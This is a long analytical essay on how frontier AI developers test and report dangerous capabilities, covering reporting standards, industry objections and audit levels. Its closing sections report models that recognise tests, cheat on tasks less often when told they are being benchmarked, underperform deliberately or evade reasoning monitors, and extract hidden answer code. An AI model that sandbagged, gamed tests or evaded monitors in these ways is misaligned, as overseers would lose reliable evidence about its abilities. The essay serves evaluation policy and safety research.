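Companies scored best on how hard and how often they would test, and worst on what would count as failing. OpenAI gave one measurable threshold, for AI that speeds up its own development. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. Most thresholds were closer to "meaningful uplift", without a definition of "meaningful". No company promised anything like keeping the jailbreak success rate below 1%. A developer could follow such a framework faithfully and still decide after the test what the result meant.

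OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them depart from even a clear threshold because of what competitors did. Anthropic wrote that if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, it might lower its own requirements, since its model would then add little to the risk. Whether or not that argument is sound, a developer that relies on it should state it in the test plan. Halden's plan doesn't include it, so if Halden released H-4 because a rival had just released a more dangerous model, a reader could see that it had departed from the plan.

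The zeros for interference show that a framework can lag behind practice. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic in October 2026, even though Anthropic removed much of the evidence. Practice can also lag behind a framework, as when xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI also dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version of August 2025. By then, Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

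*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also has limits. Its scores cover written commitments, not what companies do or how well they do it. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, but that ranking probably deserves less weight. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but gave Meta 5% instead of 21%, because it considered model reports and research as well as frameworks.

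The study covers only companies that have a framework. Six others, including Mistral AI and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and Minimax, had promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published it. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

### Support for standards that do not exist yet

OpenAI has gone furthest in endorsing common standards in general. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announced that the company had helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia is meant to turn international standards and existing frameworks into specific criteria that third parties can check. If it succeeds, an assessor in one country could rely on an assessment done in another instead of repeating it, and a company building an application could reuse evidence about the model inside it.

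OpenAI also lists other bodies in which it takes part, including the international committee that writes ISO's AI standards and a consortium led by NIST. This gives OpenAI a say in the rules under which others will assess it. That is normal in standard-setting, and the companies' engineers know things that outsiders don't, but people without a stake need a say too.

The statement doesn't mention STREAM or PREP-Eval. It repeats the main requests in OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, which include only one of the five items compared above, elicitation. The other four are sample sizes, margins of error, conditions that would overturn a conclusion, and pre-registration. Appia could still add these, since its specifications are yet to come. Its first drafts will be better evidence than the announcement of what OpenAI is prepared to accept.

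### From 2024 to late 2026

Google's record shows how uneven progress has been. In Seoul in May 2024, the company promised to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published it a week later (Fortune, 2025). When the first version appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre, and Google said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family" (Fortune, 2025). The report that Reed and colleagues scored came out at the end of June, about three months after the launch. The following year's report on Gemini 4 Argon is far more extensive.

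| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Companies promise safety frameworks in Seoul. Google publishes the first version of its own. |
| March 2025 | Google launches Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. |
| April to June 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish the three reports that Reed and colleagues later score. |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a model card. |
| August 2025 | McCaslin and colleagues publish STREAM. |
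| October 2025 | Reed and colleagues publish their comparison. |
| November 2025 | Google publishes a separate safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. |
| December 2025 | SaferAI's researchers rate twelve frameworks. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes the third version of its safety policy. |
| April 2026 | Google publishes version 3.1 of its framework. |
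| May and June 2026 | OpenAI publishes its playbook for outside evaluators and its statement on shared standards. |
| August 2026 | Anthropic announces a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. |
| September 2026 | OpenAI corrects its published scores for GPT-6 Astra. |
| October 2026 | Google publishes its report on Gemini 4 Argon. |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2. |

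By November 2025, Google had begun publishing its framework results separately from its model cards, starting with the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind has issued four versions of the framework since May 2024. Frequent revision is reasonable when the science is young, but a commitment in one version can disappear from the next. The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without explaining why, and that without a change log, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

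A reporting standard can only improve reports that developers choose to publish. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". A governance expert was worried by Google's plan to publish one full report per model family, since a version fine-tuned for hacking or coding can behave quite differently from the original. Developers who adopt STREAM will therefore need a rule for which versions it covers, and they should set that rule before they know how the versions perform.

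It is also hard to tell how much of the growth since 2025 is due to STREAM or any other voluntary standard, because the EU's obligations took effect in the same month that STREAM appeared and California's law followed five months later. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as focused on specific regulatory obligations, which include model reporting. Scoring the autumn 2026 reports by Reed and colleagues' method would show how much has changed since spring 2025. STREAM's own influence would be clearest in the items that the laws do not appear to require, such as how long staff had to consider the results and whether any of them disagreed.

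## What do developers object to?

Developers and their trade associations have made their written objections mostly in comments on drafts of the EU's code of practice and of American guidance. Most of these comments predate STREAM and PREP-Eval, though many of the objections would apply to both. The companies have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but some of their complaints are right, and a standard that took account of them would be better.

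### Methods that go out of date

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods "become outdated within months". METR's one-hour threshold from 2024 illustrates the problem. If lawmakers had adopted it, every new frontier model would now exceed it, and officials could not use it to tell which ones to worry about.

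This is a good objection to a rule that names particular tests or scores, but not to one about what developers must report. Anthropic seems to agree, since the same post asks for a law requiring the largest developers to publish a system card that summarises their test procedures and results, with redactions where publication would endanger the public.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the most direct objection to pre-registration in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on its members' practices. The report accepts that registration helps to prevent confirmation bias, "fishing" for results and changes to the criteria after the fact, and that it gives others time to review the method. But testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it, so the Forum concludes that pre-registration "may sometimes be undesirable".

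Testers do find flaws that way. But Carro and colleagues anticipated the complaint that registration prevents exploration. They call it unfounded because testers may depart from the plan if they explain why. PREP-Eval also includes a pilot that should catch many flaws before the scored run.

That reply is not quite complete, because a change that testers make after seeing the results looks suspicious even when it fixes a real mistake. A careful developer might prefer filing no plan to explaining five departures from one. Setting the rules for repairs in advance helps. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, discovers after the scored run that its answer key is wrong for eight LabFix questions. If H-4 lost the point on all eight and Halden drops them, the score rises from 56% to 58% (112/192). If Halden had looked for mistakes only among the questions H-4 got right, it might have found eight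 there instead and reported 54% (104/192). Halden's plan already requires that two virologists who have not seen H-4's answers find each mistake. It should also require them to check all 200 questions.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) made a broader point in comments to NIST that September. A program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so its makers can specify the tests in advance. The abilities and risks of a general-purpose model are much harder to specify. No amendment procedure fully solves this problem, since a plan can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. That is a reason to leave time for open-ended red-teaming alongside any planned tests, but it doesn't justify leaving LabFix unplanned, because Halden knew which 200 questions it was going to ask. The Forum still asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose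 models, and said it strongly supported bringing the testing of such models into international standards.

### Prompts and tools that hold a model back

In its first paper on best practices, published in July 2024, the Frontier Model Forum warned that small differences in wording can greatly change a model's score, and advised testers to use several kinds of prompt for each task. Its 2025 report on capability assessments adds that tools change quickly, so a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. The Forum describes these as limitations of the tests, not as objections to protocols, but they would seriously weaken any protocol that fixed one prompt and one set of tools for every model.

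The report also suggests how to avoid the fault, because its advice on prompts depends on the test's purpose. In a relative capability assessment, testers compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough, and they prompt both the same way. In a bottleneck assessment, they test for a skill that experts believe most would-be attackers lack. They try to match what real attackers could get out of the model, using a version that seldom refuses and perhaps some extra fine-tuning. LabFix is a bottleneck assessment, so limiting H-4 to the prompts that suited an older model would be a mistake.

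The protocol can set the analysis and a minimum elicitation effort in advance, and let testers improve the prompts and tools until the scored run begins. This answers the objection as it applies to the scored run.

Tools that appear after the release are harder to deal with. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for them, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time. Halden's rule requires the whole 95% interval to be below 60%, so H-4 can get at most 106 answers right, if the questions are treated as independent. If Halden expects new tools to add five points over the next six months, the interval must be below 55%, and the limit falls to 96. The five points would be a guess, but if Halden registered it, other people could argue with it, and Halden could not quietly reduce it after seeing the score.

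### Paperwork and release dates

Google agreed in July 2025 to sign the EU's code, but Kent Walker of its parent company, Alphabet, warned against "steps that slow approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets" (Euronews, 2025).

Companies had complained in more detail while the code was still in draft. Germany's register of lobbyists contains three unsigned papers on the drafts, two apparently from Microsoft and one apparently from Google, judging by their time stamps. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the entry for Microsoft's German subsidiary, has the same date and time, to the second, as the page that links to two of the papers. Google's Lobbyregister entry matches the page for the third.

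The first of the Microsoft papers, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objects to requiring companies to report every six months on whether they have followed their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. It says this would divert safety engineers and researchers into "producing redundant documentation", and proposes updating reports only after a major shift in a model's risks. The Google paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, likewise says that six-monthly reports would keep essential staff from their main work. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve European digital associations still found the reporting duties in the third draft too cumbersome.

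Documentation takes up staff time under any standard, so no redesign will remove this objection entirely. None of the three papers gives a figure for how much time it takes. A policy paper from Anthropic asks developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, so Anthropic evidently finds that interval manageable. The burden would be heavier for a small company. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would exempt smaller developers, perhaps those below $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital.

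Reporting only after major shifts would save work, but the developer would decide what counts as major, and five small improvements in elicitation might go unreported because each seemed too minor to mention. Publishing a dated statement every six months that nothing has changed would take very little work and would give outsiders a specific claim to hold the developer to.

Planning a single test takes less work than writing these reports. According to the Forum's 2025 report, testers can complete a relative capability assessment within days, and a bottleneck assessment near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after they receive the model. They can write most of the plan while the model is still training. If they started planning only after receiving it, another week of writing could well delay the release.

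Carro and colleagues expected evaluators to complain about the amount of work up front. They accept that registration brings some work forward, such as choosing the analysis, but reply that testers who leave it until later may collect data that cannot support the analysis they want. They also concede that PREP-Eval may take more resources than writing a report at the end, because testers have to document every phase. They think reusable materials and fewer badly designed tests partly offset this, but they offer no measurements.

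Carro and colleagues admit that PREP-Eval suits neither very short timelines nor purely exploratory work, so a frontier developer with only a few days for an assessment could cite these limits as a reason not to use the protocol. A better response would be to register one page stating the claim, the model version, the scoring rule and the threshold. Carro and colleagues allow something similar for teams that work in short cycles, which make a quick pass through the first three phases, register the result, collect comments and then revise the plan before the full evaluation.

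The later of the two Microsoft papers, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objects to filing too early. Under that draft, a developer would have sent officials its capability forecasts and its plans for assessing the model four weeks after first notifying them of it, usually before training had ended. The paper says this would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture of model reliability". That is probably true of the filing as a description of the finished model. However, the plans would have been a close to ideal record of what the developer intended to test, because they were made before anyone could know the results, and officials could have required them without the forecasts.

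CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies, also objected that the final code put companies that signed it at a disadvantage to those that did not. This is a reasonable objection to any voluntary standard that costs money to follow, but it supports binding every developer as much as it supports relaxing the code.

### Hazards, leaks and trade secrets

The Frontier Model Forum (2024) told NIST that too much transparency about evaluations could help attackers get around a model's protections. It could also ruin the tests, because published questions may end up in later models' training data. CCIA Europe (2024) said that the second draft of the EU's code would jeopardise trade secrets and threaten the security of AI models. These dangers limit what any standard can ask developers to publish.

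In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* set out which details of a biology test the Forum's members thought they could safely share, and with whom. It has three tiers: the public, trusted networks (such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers), and the few parties responsible for protecting the model. The table compares these tiers with STREAM's reporting criteria.

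| Detail | The Forum's tier | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Public, without hazardous details | Public, with redactions |
| Human baseline | Public | Public, with the time allowed and resources available |
| Threat model | Trusted networks for the full version | Public description of who might misuse the model and how |
| Elicitation | Trusted networks, though the hours spent could be public | Public, with prompts, tools and settings |
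| Data used to improve the model's biology scores | Private | Fine-tuning data needed for full credit on elicitation |

The Forum wants every report on a benchmark to print one example question, and STREAM also has a criterion for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum, but none of their three reports that Reed and colleagues scored met STREAM's criterion, and all three came out after the Forum's paper. Fear of helping attackers can't fully explain the omission, because the companies' own industry body had already judged a redacted question safe to print.

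They disagree most about elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish the details, but there was too little consensus to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent, or general principles such as the use of tools. A reader who knew only that Halden's two engineers had spent two weeks on prompts could not tell whether they had tried anything sensible. An attestation from an institute that had examined the prompts would mostly resolve that doubt without helping attackers.

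Under the Forum's scheme, what a developer should disclose can also depend on the result. Some experts argued for more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may keep most of the details private. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the developer sees the score before deciding what is too hazardous to publish. Halden could state in its plan what it will publish if H-4 is cleared and what it will publish if not. Readers could then tell whether Halden left out a detail for the reason it gave.

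The Forum would let evaluators share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Halden could open a sealed test plan on the same schedule.

The Forum recommends preventing leaks by publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest. Halden can do this with little risk by publishing a few of the 50 questions it used only for tuning prompts. Publishing 20 of the 200 scored questions would be riskier. If H-4's successor had memorised those 20 and was otherwise no better than H-4, its score would rise from 56% to about 60%, which is the threshold.

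Most of the trade secrets that the three lobbying papers mention, such as the model's architecture, the amount of training data, the number of parameters and the energy used in training, have little to do with testing. A reader needs none of these to judge a LabFix score. The objection is stronger for elicitation methods, because a technique that makes a model perform better in a test may also make it a better product. Here, too, a developer can use an attestation instead of publishing the method.

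### Immature methods and scarce evaluators

In 2024, NIST asked for comments on an earlier draft about the misuse of AI models. Abbate and Lekas of SIIA, a software industry association, objected that many of its recommendations depended on measurement methods and technical standards that did not exist yet. They asked NIST to label such recommendations "aspirational", and worried that lawmakers would turn voluntary guidance into rules without considering how hard it was to follow.

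Labels are an easy and sensible remedy. NIST took a step towards them in 2026, when it asked which practices in its draft on benchmarks were established and which were still emerging. Companies were well placed to answer, but no frontier developer appears to have published a response.

Immature methods also give developers reason to be modest about their own conclusions. Halden can't reasonably tell officials that nobody knows how to measure skill in virology and then tell the public that LabFix has shown that H-4 lacks it. If the methods are weak, outsiders need more detail about how a developer used them, so this objection supports reporting standards.

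Some in the industry have asked for more standardisation. TechNet (2025), a lobby group whose members include leading AI developers, praised NIST for not "mandating prescriptive" testing methods, but also asked for a library of mathematically defined metrics from which each organisation could choose those that suited it. Such a library would make results easier to compare, but a tester could still try six metrics and report the most flattering one, so testers would still need to register their choice before the run.

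Companies have objected most specifically to compulsory outside evaluation. The later Microsoft paper calls evaluation science and its standards "nascent" and says that few outsiders are qualified to assess a model's systemic risks. It also opposes requiring a developer's own testers to have particular qualifications, such as a PhD, because nobody has shown that such rules lead to better evaluations. The objection to requiring PhDs is fair, since a talented red-teamer may have no degree, and a developer can describe its testers' experience whether or not they have doctorates.

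The shortage of evaluators is also a real problem, but the final code's exemption already allows for it. CCIA Europe nevertheless called the code's safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", and gave external evaluations as an example. CCIA Europe's later *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) says that the draft rules for the European Commission's own evaluations of AI models need "significant improvements".

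The Microsoft paper proposes that the code encourage outside assessment before a release only if three conditions hold: the model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacks the expertise to assess them, and the developer can find a qualified assessor. The expertise condition would exclude many of the cases that matter most, because the companies that build the most capable models tend to have the most expertise. Those companies would still have a financial interest in the result of their own assessments.

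## Would better protocols and reports be enough?

Other critics think the proposals require too little. Halden, the invented developer, could register its plan, follow it exactly and earn full marks for its report on H-4 without giving the public good reason to believe that H-4 is safe. LabFix might have little to do with the real danger, or H-4 might have detected that it was being tested.

### The premises behind a pass

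Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine the step from "the model failed our test" to "the model is safe". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. For a model that already exists, they say the step depends on at least three assumptions:

1. The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
2. A model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous ones.
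3. The testers got the model to perform about as well as it can.

The second assumption is a demanding form of construct validity. If H-4 could suggest a simpler method that rarely fails, a beginner would hardly need help with troubleshooting, so a low LabFix score would not be reassuring.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. Experts can work out what an attacker would try, and testers can have better access than attackers, including fine-tuning and versions without safety training. They see no current way to justify the assumptions for a model that causes harm on its own, because such a model might find a route that no person had thought of, or underperform on purpose.

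Developers also use tests to judge whether the next model will be dangerous, by looking for precursors, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This requires seven assumptions. Three are the ones above, applied to precursors and future threats. The other four are that the precursors do appear first, that the gap between them and the dangerous ability is large enough, that the developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, and that its forecasts are accurate.

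A particular problem is that the whole gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability can fall between two tests. Suppose Halden tests a model each time it doubles the computing used in training, at 1, 2 and 4 units. If the precursor appears at 2.1 units and the dangerous ability at 3.5, the test at 2 units finds nothing, and the model already has the dangerous ability by the next test. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can predict how large such a gap will be, or whether there will be one.

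Doubts about each assumption also compound. If the first three assumptions were independent and each 90% likely, the chance that all three held would be 73%. For all seven, it would be 48%. A false assumption removes the reason for thinking the test showed the model to be safe, though it doesn't make the model dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify their assumptions, publicly where that is safe, and to have outside experts review the justifications. Developers would have to stop work on high-risk systems if tests revealed too much danger, or if the assumptions were not very likely to hold. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot justify several of the assumptions today, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would halt much of frontier development. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models are.

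A government could require the list without also requiring the halt. Even that would go beyond STREAM, under which Halden can earn full credit without arguing that it has considered every serious threat.

### What an auditor could add

Readers could challenge a published list of assumptions, but they could not check most of the facts behind it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public transparency can't solve this problem, because many of the decisive details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors examine the details in private and publish their conclusions. The 48 authors include Paskov and Reuel, who worked on PREP-Eval and Evaluation Cards, so the paper extends the reporting standards more than it competes with them.

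Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate report on one model can mislead readers about the company. Halden might test H-4 carefully while its own staff use a version with no safeguards, or it might loosen a filter a week after the release. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much an audit can establish.

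| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could add to Halden's report | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of the model, with filters on and off | Outsiders ran their own tests on H-4 and found no glaring problem | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything Halden concealed |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to the model's internals, samples of testing logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Outsiders repeated a sample of Halden's tests, and the H-4 on sale is the model that Halden tested | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
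| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Halden has no large training run that it failed to disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | The findings hold even if Halden tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the main duties in California's law, would spend 0.2% of that revenue on a $1 million audit. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the group thought neither was feasible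 yet, but that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows roughly what the lowest level looks like. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. That right of approval is hard to reconcile with the position of Brundage and colleagues, who would let a company correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions.

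An audit could also catch some abuses of pre-registration. An AAL-2 auditor who sampled the logs might notice that Halden had left some tests out of its report. The simplest abuse, a secret run of LabFix before Halden filed its plan, would be harder to find, because AAL-3 auditors would mostly be looking for large undisclosed training runs, and only the description of AAL-4 includes small hidden jobs like this.

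Better audits would still need protocols, because an auditor needs a record of what the company planned to do. At AAL-2, auditors check that a company ran its tests as it described them. Without a written protocol, an auditor could confirm that H-4 gave 112 right answers, but not when Halden decided to count refusals as wrong.

### Peer review for safety claims

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at Oxford (2026) want conferences' existing reviewers to enforce such standards. They argue that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition benchmark, but a report that a red team got no serious help with weapons from a model seldom includes the test protocol. The group's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. It had a public technical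 report and independent evaluations, yet outsiders still could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety.

The rule would cover papers that use results to argue that a frontier model is safe enough, below a threshold or adequately protected. It would not cover papers that only report benchmark scores. Authors would list each safety claim with the model version tested, the test environment, the tools and the uncertainties. They would also assign each claim to one of three tiers.

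| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and version, so that others can rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| 2, controlled | Publication is risky but confidential review is feasible | The same kind of material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
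| 3, restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and the reasons for withholding the evidence | Context only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The third tier is the best idea in the proposal. If Halden refused to show LabFix even to a confidential panel, it could mention that it had run an internal test, but it could not conclude that H-4 was below the threshold. This rule isn't specific to conferences, and the EU's AI Office could apply it to the summaries that developers publish.

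Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the second tier with an invented model, which its makers say stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 confidential prompts. The accompanying scope statement admits that they tried only the simplest prompting, did not estimate the grader's error rate and did not control for the model's awareness of being tested. A panel that read this should ask for a weaker claim. (The example could have used a reviewer itself, since it also says that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%.)

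The proposal would start with five questions on the conference's checklist for authors. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government institutes would confidentially review at most five papers. The third year would add public labels and penalties, up to rejection of a paper.

The group answers five objections. The first is that dangerous details must stay secret. The group replies that a few trusted people can review them, as medical ethics boards do with patients' data. Others fear that stricter rules would drive companies away from the conference. The group replies that a company can always make a narrower claim, and that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't satisfy even a confidential panel. Another objection is that a model may behave differently in use than under test. The group concedes this but says the scope statement at least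 makes the difference traceable.

Its answer to concerns about bias and leaks is less convincing. Panel members would have to withdraw if they had worked with a paper's authors in the previous five years, and the conference would log their access to the material. But there are few experts, and the withdrawal rule could exclude many of the government staff who know these models best, because they have tested them with the companies.

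The remaining objection is that companies don't need a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review makes it more credible. That may be true of new training methods, but the claims that justify a release appear in model reports, which companies can publish on release day without peer review. A panel that reads five papers a year, months after the models are released, would have little influence on release decisions. It could still show other institutions how confidential review works.

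### Models that recognise a test

A more basic problem is that models increasingly show signs of knowing when they are being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was under evaluation. According to the commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was being tested 9.6% of the time in tasks not originally designed as tests, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the overview of its GPT-6.2 system card (17 November 2026), which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

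A model's awareness that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model reduced its cheating this much whenever it recognised a test, the test would understate its cheating rate almost fivefold, and extra runs would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

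A model might deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities. Suppose H-4 could answer 70% of the LabFix questions, but deliberately gave a wrong answer to every question it recognised as part of a safety test. It would need to recognise only about a quarter of the questions to bring its score down to 53%, low enough for Halden to clear it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This result does not show that the model does so unprompted.

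Good results also become harder to interpret. OpenAI built a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better alignment, while the commentary argues that Astra probably recognised the trap. Both explanations fit a score of zero. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also says that if a model reasons openly about its grading during an evaluation, testers can treat that evaluation much like one whose questions have leaked.

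A protocol can make testers record such signs. The scope statement proposed by Vishwarupe and colleagues covers awareness, as do Reuel and colleagues' design-stage checks. Halden could promise to count the LabFix transcripts in which H-4 mentions a test, and not to clear the model if there are more than ten. This would be better than nothing, but it would count only what H-4 writes down. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Worse, Halden could meet the limit by training H-4 to stop mentioning tests.

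Halden could also copy peralice's experiment and run LabFix with and without a line announcing a test. A large difference would be a clear warning, but no difference could mean either that being tested doesn't affect H-4's behavior or that H-4 detected the test in both runs.

Public registration could even make the problem worse, because later models trained on a published plan might recognise LabFix more easily. AAL-2 auditors would use their access to a model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, but Brundage and colleagues describe such underperformance as difficult to detect.

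### An honest report of a weak test

A fair reply to much of this criticism of the reporting standards is that a report has served its purpose if it exposes a weak test.

METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reports that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Readers who know this can discount the time horizon, which would have been misleading on its own.

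This reply assumes that somebody will act on what the report exposes. OpenAI disclosed the signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra and released the model, as its rules presumably allowed. Readers of a report can't stop a release, and neither PREP-Eval nor STREAM says what a developer must do when a test turns out to be weak. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development, while Vishwarupe and colleagues would make the developer give up the claim, a much smaller penalty that is probably easier to introduce.

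Testers also cannot report a weakness they have not found. METR could count only the cheating it detected. If a model performs below its ability without leaving a trace, testers who follow every item of both standards will still publish the wrong result, and their readers will have no reason to doubt it.
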